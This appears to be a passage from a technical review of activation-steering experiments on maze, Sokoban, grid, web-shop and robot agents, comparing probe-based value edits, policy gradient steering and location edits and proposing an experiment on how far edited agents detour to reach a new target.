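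The team defined a move's value by how few steps would remain after it, based on the squares revealed to the model so far and treating the rest as open. They then trained a linear probe to read the values of all four moves from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The probe ranked the best move first in about 98% of cases or more. In 34% to 58% of cases, depending on the model, the probe was right and the model's choice was wrong. The opposite happened in less than 2%.

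A second probe estimated the remaining distance from every square on the map. On squares where a known wall forced a detour, it was far more accurate than grid distance. The models' activations therefore contain something like a value map that accounts for walls. But the team did not compare the probe with one trained directly on the list of known walls. On such a small grid, a weighted sum of the walls might predict the distances fairly well, so the probe could be doing some of the calculation itself.

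The results also complicate Arghal and colleagues' finding that an inaccurate internal map could explain many of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong moves. In the newer study, a probe recovered the status of 96% of squares from the same model, and an inaccurate map was rarely the cause of its wrong moves. The smaller grids and the running list of known squares probably explain much of the difference.

To make the models act on these values, Luo and colleagues first added the probe's direction to the activations, scaled to produce the desired change in value. This had little effect on the models' choices. They then used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one square was open in one and blocked in the other. For each pair, they recorded the changes in the four decoded distances and in the activations, and they fitted a linear map from the distance changes to the activation changes. This map converts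 a desired change in value into the change in activations that normally accompanies it. Edits made with the map shifted the models' preferences more consistently, mainly in later layers. Random edits of the same size did not, nor did edits from a map fitted to shuffled pairs.

In the final test, the probe identified the best move at each step and the edit pushed the model toward it. The grid results come from 100 maps the team had set aside. The other task was WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model searches, clicks on products and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase fits an instruction.

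| Model | Grid: goal reached | Grid: runs with a loop | WebShop: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 30% | 85% → 64% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 43% → 38% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 68% | 41% → 32% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

The smaller Qwen model's gain on the grid is too large to be due to chance. The other two models gained six and nine maps out of 100, which could be luck unless nearly every changed outcome was an improvement. The team also replaced moves into known walls or off the grid with the probe's best valid move, so some of the gain may have come directly from the probe's moves.

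In WebShop, the value of a click was the average reward from 40 sampled continuations. The probe ranked pairs of products correctly about 80% of the time. As on the grid, the models often chose the worse product when the probe ranked the pair correctly (40% to 44% of cases). They chose the better product when the probe ranked the pair incorrectly in 8% to 13% of cases, which was more often than on the grid. With a less reliable probe, repeated edits will sometimes push the model toward the worse product.

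An agent that followed the grid probe would presumably reach nearly every goal, so most of the remaining failures come from the weak link between value and action. The effects of the edits also suggest that this link is weak. On a grid, a right step and a wrong step always differ by two moves in remaining distance. The edits for the two Qwen models were scaled to change that difference by 12.5 moves, but they changed only 24% and 37% of decisions.

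None of these edits gives the model a new goal. If the experimenter pushed it toward some other square at each step, the experimenter would be supplying the whole route, as when a plan edit marks every square. A better test would rewrite the map of remaining distances for a new target and let the model choose its moves. Luo and colleagues did not try this. Their results suggest that even a complete and correct edit of that map might leave the agent stuck in a pocket, so the experimenter should check the decoded values and the agent's moves separately.

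### A choice between two routes

An edit can also act directly on the choice of move. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) tested several ways of doing this on a small grid where an agent could reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. Like the maze agent, this one had no memory. Without an edit, it took the upper route with probability 0.43, and the edits were meant to make it prefer that route.

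The standard method, contrastive steering, subtracts the average activations of lower-route runs from those of upper-route runs and adds the difference to the network's activations during later runs. With this edit, the agent took the upper route with probability 0.41, slightly less often than before. Two other methods that compare the two groups' activations gave probabilities of 0.45 and 0.49, while a random edit gave 0.45.

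The reason is easy to prove for two demonstrations, one by each route. Both pass through the square where the routes divide. The network receives the same observation there in both, so it produces the same activations, *h*. The contrast at that square is

*h* − *h* = 0

The averages over whole runs do differ, because the demonstrations visit different squares after the fork. But that difference reflects which side of the grid the agent is on after it has chosen, so adding it won't necessarily affect the choice. This argument doesn't apply to the cheese vector, because only one of its two observations contained cheese, or to an agent with memory if the two runs had different histories before the fork.

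The same problem would arise in a pocket if an experimenter contrasted runs in which a memoryless agent escaped with runs in which it stayed inside. At each square of the corridor, the activations would be the same in both groups. The average activations would differ only because the groups visited squares at different rates and only the successful runs reached the squares outside. The contrast would contain no direct information about the decision to step back.

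Policy gradient steering, the method that Poupart and colleagues propose, uses the moves as well as the activations. For each recorded move, it calculates which small change to the activations would have made that move more likely. It then weights these changes by how well the run went and averages them into one vector:

*v* = average of (G − *b*) ∇ₕ log π(*a* | *o*)

Here π(*a* | *o*) is the probability of the chosen move *a* given the observation *o*, G is the reward that followed, *b* is a baseline, such as the average reward, and ∇ₕ is the gradient with respect to the activations. At the fork, the activations are identical, but the changes that favour going up differ from those that favour going down, so the vector isn't zero. The method resembles a single step of retraining, except that it leaves the weights unchanged and produces a vector that the experimenter can scale or remove.

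With this vector, the agent took the upper route with probability 0.82. Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights, reached 0.86. With only two demonstrations, the vector still reached 0.82, while contrastive steering stayed at 0.40. The method also worked in the other direction, raising the probability of the lower route from 0.57 to 0.83.

The paths were only about four steps long. The published move probabilities suggest a ring of eight squares around a blocked centre, with the start and the goal on opposite sides. The grid distance between them would then be 2 and the shortest path 4, so by the equation L = D + 2*a each route would have exactly one step that moves away from the goal. The unedited agent already managed both routes, so the experiment measures how well the edit controls which side the agent chooses. It does not measure how far the edit could make the agent move away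 from the goal.

The move probabilities also show a side effect. The same vector acts on every square, so it partly works as an action-bias edit. In the version fitted to two demonstrations, the chance of going up from the start rose from 0.42 to 0.73. But on the last square of the upper route, where the agent has to go down to reach the goal, the chance of going up also rose, from 0.05 to 0.19, and the chance of going down fell from 0.93 to 0.75. This did little harm on such a short route, and the average path grew only from 4.4 to 4.5 steps. It would do more harm in the pocket with k = 8. The agent has to go left eight times and then right twelve times, so a constant push to the left would work against it for half of the route.

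### Fixed and recomputed edits in robots

Several robotics studies from 2026 compare fixed edits with edits that a program recomputes at every step. Most edits were meant to change how a robot moved on the way to its goal, such as its speed or height. The important result for a detour test is whether the robots still reached their goals.

In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) worked with groups of eight simulated drones in rooms with obstacles. A drone succeeded if it ended within 0.8 metres of its goal without a collision. Each result is an average over 1,000 simulated rooms.

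| Edit | Goal reached, flying in formation | Goal reached, following a set speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 88.8% |
| Fixed | 0.0% | 88.2% |
| Recomputed by a trained controller | 99.4% | 89.9% |

The fixed edit ruined formation flight, where the right adjustment depends on the constantly changing positions of the other drones. It hardly affected the other task.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the recomputed edit came from a small second network trained by reinforcement learning, and in formation flight its reward included getting close to the goal. A simpler edit that the team adapted from earlier work also varied with the drone's state but involved no such training, and 97.2% of drones reached their goals in formation. Recomputing is therefore probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't guarantee success. When the team let the second network alter all 30 activations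 at the chosen layer, instead of a few features selected in advance, only 12.7% of drones succeeded.

The strength of an edit can matter as much as whether that strength is fixed. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) edited ten neurons in a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Without an edit, the arm completed 71.4% of its tasks. A strong fixed edit meant to raise the arm reduced this to 27.4%, and one meant to speed it up reduced it to 1.8%. With a trained controller that reset the strength at each step, the success rates were 73.9% and 76.1%, respectively.

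That controller was trained separately on each task, with a reward for completing it. But a much simpler controller, which only compared the arm's height or speed with a desired level, also kept success at about 71% and 72.5%. Fixed edits at a quarter of the full strength did little harm either, with average success of about 71% and 72%. The recomputed edits could drop to zero when no correction was needed, so they may have done less damage because they were weaker on average. A fixed edit with the same average strength would have been a useful control.

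On some of the tasks in *RoboIRS* (2026), success rose at moderate edit strengths and fell at larger ones, while on others it only rose or only fell. The effect also depends on which part of the model is edited. *SteerAct* (2026) reports average success on real robots of 31.1% without an edit, 52.2% with an edit to the part that encodes the model's inputs, and 33.3% with an edit to the part that produces the actions.

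A fixed edit can nevertheless redirect a robot for a whole task. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), researchers told a robot to pick up one object and put it in a basket, while a fixed edit to the activations at the object's name pointed to a different object. They ran 60 trials with three pairs of objects, moving the objects and the basket each time. The robot went for the new object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 93.3% of them. The rates were 88.3% and 75.0% for an edit built with an older way of finding features.

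Of these robot experiments, this one comes closest to giving an agent a new target. The fixed edit probably worked because it specified which object to fetch, which stayed the same throughout the task. The rest of the model could compute from the camera images where the object was and how to reach it. The researchers expect that edits to the object's position in the image will need to adapt to new observations, since that position changes with the view. The edits to the maze agent's cheese channels avoided this problem because the target stayed in the same place in the picture wherever the mouse went.

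## Which edits would probably fail first

Nobody appears to have run several kinds of edit through the same graded detours, so any ranking of them is a prediction. The expected order, starting with the earliest failure, is:

1. action-bias edits and fixed direction vectors
2. value changes that do not spread
3. location edits to a single channel
4. location edits to many channels
5. edits that change the target and leave a working planner to find the way

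"Earlier" has to be judged relative to what the network can do without an edit. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) tested unedited language models on grid tasks and broke down the results by how many more actions each task required than it would in open space. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 99% of the tasks that required at most three extra actions and 5% of those that required seventeen or more. For Kimi-K2.5, the figures were 88% and 29%. Bigger detours also meant longer plans, which probably explains part of the drop. A fair ranking would divide the edited agent's half-success depth by that of the same network with the real target object on the test square. By this measure, an edit that lasts to 4 away steps in a network that can manage 5 does better than one that lasts to 6 in a network that can manage 20.

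### Three questions about an edit

**Does the edit act before or after the network plans a route?** If it acts before, the network can still plan a way around the walls to the new target. If it acts after, it has to override the route to the old target at every square. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the study of the Heist agent, used linear probes to look for separate stages of choosing a target and planning a route. The probes identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy in the third convolutional layer, but only 76.8% in a later layer. The study concludes that the network first picks a target and then plans the route. The evidence for the second stage is weak, because the probes' accuracy for the next direction was already 63.6% in the third layer and never rose above 67.3%. The study's edits are better evidence that timing matters, because they made the agent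 take the gem first up to 50% of the time in the first layer, 12% in the second and 3% in the fourth.

The target stays in one place, so a location edit can stay the same throughout a run. A direction edit has to change as the agent goes round an obstacle, and updating it isn't always enough. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a program resets the steering each time the robot's network runs, for example by choosing the stored direction that best matches the move needed to reach an object someone has clicked on. But if the program takes the needed move to be a straight line to the target, every update in a pocket will point at the end wall.

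An updated direction can work if its source takes account of the walls. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simulated robots to follow a direction the system had learned to supply. In a U-shaped maze, they reached their goals 45.8% of the time, but only 0.2% when the researchers reversed the direction. The 42 pairs of start and goal probably include some with no bend between them, so the 45.8% may overstate how well the robots handled detours. Such a source also does some of the route-finding. For instance, the controller that recomputed the drone edits of Das and colleagues received information about neighbouring drones and the surroundings.

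An edit would probably fail early if it left some copies of the information unchanged. Keeping the Heist agent out of a region every time required editing 13 of a layer's 32 channels, and leaving out one of them could lower the success rate by up to 25%. The maze agent's signals for the next move are also redundant. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* set the 16 signals that seemed most important at one fork to zero, and the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

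Leaving some copies of the goal unedited should matter more on a detour than on an open route. The maze agent has no memory, so it must choose the edited target again at every fork. Suppose it goes wrong at 10% of tempting choices with one channel edited and at 5% with eleven. Under the constant-error model, its chance of success then falls to half after 6.6 such choices with one channel edited and after 13.5 with eleven.

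### Reasons for the order

Action-bias edits would probably fail first, because they act after any route-finding and stay the same while the right move changes. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels that hold the Sokoban agent's next move and got the move they wanted in 98.9% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the channels edited. But each edit controlled only a single move, so to get the agent round a wall this way, they would have had to choose every move themselves.

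A local value change does slightly better because it can correct the agent's course near the target. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* gave one patch of the map the same internal representation as the goal. The agent often went into the patch on its way to the real goal, but a patch far from its usual path might have had no effect.

Location edits should last longer because they come early enough for later layers to use them. Editing more channels should also help, because it leaves fewer conflicting copies of the location. Edits that only change which object the agent pursues should last longest, because the rest of the network can process the new object as it would any other.

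The table applies this reasoning to the main published edits. The last column gives a result that would count against the prediction.

| Place | Edit | What it changes | What must supply the route | Expected curve | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sokoban agent's next-move channels, held fixed | The next move | Nothing does | Collapses at the first detour | Beats the noisy greedy agent in every orientation |
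| 1 | Maze agent's top-right vector | The pull of one corner | The old route to the corner | High only where the way out leads to the corner | Equal success in all eight orientations |
| 1 | Gradient vector of Poupart and colleagues | The preference for one move | The unedited network | Holds for one fork, then drops | No drop on routes with several turns |
| 2 | Patch that resembles the goal | The attraction of nearby squares | The old route, if it passes close by | Depends on the old route more than on the retreat | Frequent arrivals far from the old route |
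| 3 | One cheese channel | One record of the target's location | Later layers | Falls early and gradually | Lasts as long as eleven channels |
| 4 | Eleven cheese channels | Most of the known records | Later layers | Falls later, but before real cheese | Matches real cheese at every depth |
| 5 | Constant added to a Heist layer | Which visible object comes first | The unedited network | Close to the curve for the usual first object | Fails much earlier than that curve |
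| 5 | Robot arm's object-name edit | Which object to fetch | The unedited network | Close to the curve for a spoken or written request | Fails much earlier than that curve |
| Apart | Sokoban plan edits | The planned route | Partly the experimenter | Depends on the unmarked part of the retreat | Falls with total depth when the unmarked part stays the same |
| Apart | Value edit of Luo and colleagues | The preference among next moves | The probe that picks the best move | Falls gradually as wrong moves add up | Sudden collapse at one depth |

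### Three idealized agents in the pocket

The agents below are simple enough that we can calculate their behavior exactly. Each starts at the closed end of the pocket, with the target four squares to the right.

The first agent has a constant bias, so it moves right whenever it can and otherwise picks at random among the open moves. The second has a local value bump. It follows correct values toward an old target in the top right corner, but the experimenter has given the new target and the four squares around it higher values than anything else. It chooses at random between equally good moves. The third has an edited target and a full search, so it always takes a shortest route.

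| Layout | Constant bias | Local value bump | Edited target, full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| End wall removed (k = 2, 4 or 8) | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives in 4 moves |
| k = 0 | Passes two rows from the target | Arrives 1 time in 16 | Arrives in 8 moves |
| k = 2 | Never leaves | Arrives 1 time in 64 | Arrives in 12 moves |
| k = 4 | Never leaves | Arrives 1 time in 256 | Arrives in 16 moves |
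| k = 8 | Never leaves | Arrives 1 time in 4,096 | Arrives in 24 moves |

With k = 0, the constant-bias agent eventually steps far enough up or down to clear the flat wall, then walks right along its new row and misses the target. In the deeper pockets, it endlessly steps back one square and returns to the end wall. A noisier version would get out of shallow pockets as often as the noisy greedy agent does, since both tend to move right inside the corridor, but it would still need luck to hit the target.

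The local-bump agent leaves every pocket easily because its old values already lead out. Once it has cleared the top wall, moving up and moving right are equally good for reaching the old target. To get next to a raised square, it has to choose right k + 4 times in a row, which has a probability of (1/2)^(k+4). Its success therefore falls steeply with depth, but only because a deeper pocket puts the exit farther from the new target. If the old target were in the top left corner, the agent would never reach the new target, even with the end wall removed.

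Both agents have failed by k = 0, so their half-success depths are nearly the same, and the order of the first two is the least certain part of the ranking. Recording where failed runs end would distinguish the two agents, because one gets stuck inside the pocket and the other walks to its old target.

The third agent succeeds at every depth only because its search has no limit. If it could trace routes of at most 15 moves, it would succeed at k = 0 and k = 2 and fail at the other two depths. If its search stayed unlimited but the edit worked in only 70% of runs, it would succeed in 70% of runs at every depth.

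Some planners are greedy even with the correct target. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) tested programs that use a trained model of the world to predict where possible actions lead, then rank those actions by the final goal. They succeeded 9.2% of the time on average, compared with 55.7% when they used learned intermediate targets instead. On a task called PushT, 100 of the 125 failures with the final goal were stalls, while all 89 successes with intermediate targets took a detour. Two rounds of search with an intermediate target beat thirty with the final goal on every task. An edited target used by this kind of planner could fail as early as an action-bias edit.

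### Why plan edits stand apart

The ranking excludes plan edits and the value edits of Luo and colleagues because both can supply the whole route. An agent given the whole route could match the third idealized agent's success curve even if nothing in its network represented the target.

Adding a wall across the marked route after the agent sets off would help distinguish pursuing the target from only following the marks. An agent that pursues the target should look for another way round, while one that only follows the marks should stop at the wall. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, the unedited Sokoban agent replanned around a new wall, but toward a real target that it could see. If the target is a bare square, the network might have nothing to replan toward.

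### What could upset the order

An action bias may happen to push the agent out of the pocket. If an edit makes the agent step left four times out of five, and the pocket opens to the left, the agent leaves an eight-square corridor in about 13 moves, compared with about 146,000 if the bias is to the right. A leftward bias alone can't bring the agent back to a target on the right, but an old preference for the top right corner might if the bias is weak enough. In a few layouts, the lowest-ranked edit could therefore do better than all the others. Reporting results separately for each of the eight orientations would show this.

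Edits can also make an agent leave a dead end without giving it any information about the target. *The Value Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in language models' activations that reflects whether the model is on the right track. Pushing the activations toward low value makes the model backtrack, and pushing them toward high value makes it persist. A language-model agent with the low-value edit might get out of shallow pockets sooner than one with an edited target, only because it gives up on each attempt more quickly.

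A strong location edit might keep working over longer detours than a weak trained preference. The ranking assumes that real cheese on the test square does at least as well as any edit, but the mouse often ignores real cheese far from the top right corner, and an edit can push activations well beyond what real cheese produces. In the Heist agent, most successful redirections from editing a single spot in one channel required values above the 99.9th percentile of the normal range. In the maze agent of Mini and colleagues, however, stronger edits did not make up for missing channels.

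The most serious objection is that the maze agent may never have planned. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* suggests that separate components of the network each favor a particular move, and that the last layers add up their contributions. The components respond to where the path leads, so the agent isn't simply greedy. But they may have learned to do this only for routes to the top right. If so, every location edit would fail at about the same detour depth, however many channels it changed.

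The network might also find routes by something like dead-end filling, though nobody has tested this. Real cheese is in the input from the first layer, which could keep its corridor from being filled in. An edit halfway through the network would come after some of the filling, when the network might already treat the corridor to an empty target square as closed. The gap between real and edited cheese would then grow with the length of the dead end that contains the target, whether or not the route leads away from the target first.

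### The smallest useful experiment

The published studies did not measure how far an edited agent will move away from a target to reach it. Luo and colleagues, for example, tracked how the models' preferences changed with the strength of the edit. Arghal and colleagues copied activations into GPT-OSS-20B from grids where the goal or the agent was in a different place, but checked only the next move.

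The maze agent and the tools for editing it are public, so a first test requires no training. It could use five main conditions:

- real cheese on the test square
- the edit to eleven channels
- the edit to one channel
- a fixed bias in the last convolutional layer, where channel 121 signals "up" and channel 73 "right"
- no edit and no cheese

Another 20 conditions would use random edits. To make these comparable with the real edits, the experimenter could borrow the method that Poupart and colleagues used to calibrate their vectors. It sets the strength of an edit *v* to

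α = √(2ε / *v*ᵀF*v*)

Here ε is the permitted change in the move probabilities, and the matrix F describes how sensitive those probabilities are to the activations. The formula is an approximation for small edits, so the actual change needs checking.

Mazes of 15 by 15 squares are small enough for real cheese to attract the mouse fairly often. The experimenter could generate many of them and select routes of 20 moves with 0, 2, 4 or 8 away steps, matched for the target's distance from the mouse's usual route, since that distance also affects success. Using 120 mazes at each depth gives 480 in total and 12,000 combinations of maze and condition. Calculating the exact chance of arrival takes one run of the network for each of a maze's 127 open squares. That makes about 1.5 million runs of a small network, which would probably take one graphics card a few hours.

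According to the ranking, the fixed bias should fail first, then the single channel, then the eleven channels, and real cheese last. If success with real cheese has already collapsed at 2 away steps, the experimenter can't test this order with this agent and should try one that learned with a larger cheese region. The experimenter can't test the second place in the ranking with either the maze agent or the Sokoban agent, because both networks estimate the value of their situation but don't use that estimate to choose moves.

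The Sokoban agent can test the last place. No published study appears to have edited its target channels to move a target. The pocket needs a small change, because the agent has to push a box to the target. With k = 2, the map could look like this, where A is the agent, B the box, T the test square and # a wall:

```
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . # # # .
. . . B A # T
. . . # # # .
```

The agent pushes the box left out of the pocket, up two squares, right along the top and down to the test square. This takes 17 moves, and the box's route has k + 2 away steps, as in the original pocket. The map is k + 5 columns wide, so k = 3 is the deepest version that fits the eight columns the agent trained on. Deeper pockets would require a larger board and the less accurate substitute for the network's output layer.

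The experimenter would compare a real target on the test square with an edit to the eight target channels at that square, and would repeat the edit at every tick because the network receives the image again each time. Many channels store information a square or more away from the location it describes, and some of the eight also respond to boxes or to the agent.

The edit could fail for a reason unrelated to detours. Taufeeque and colleagues found that target channels in the first layer help stop a plan from growing past the target. Activating them on a bare square might therefore end plans there without starting any, so a third condition should also plant the path fragment described earlier.

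The prediction about which edit fails last holds if the path channels show a route growing back from the false target and around the pocket at every depth the agent can manage with a real target. If routes grow but fade sooner than they do with a real target, the edit is a weaker source of routes than the picture. If routes grow only from the planted fragment, the eight channels can't set a new target by themselves, and the edit that works should be classed as a plan edit.
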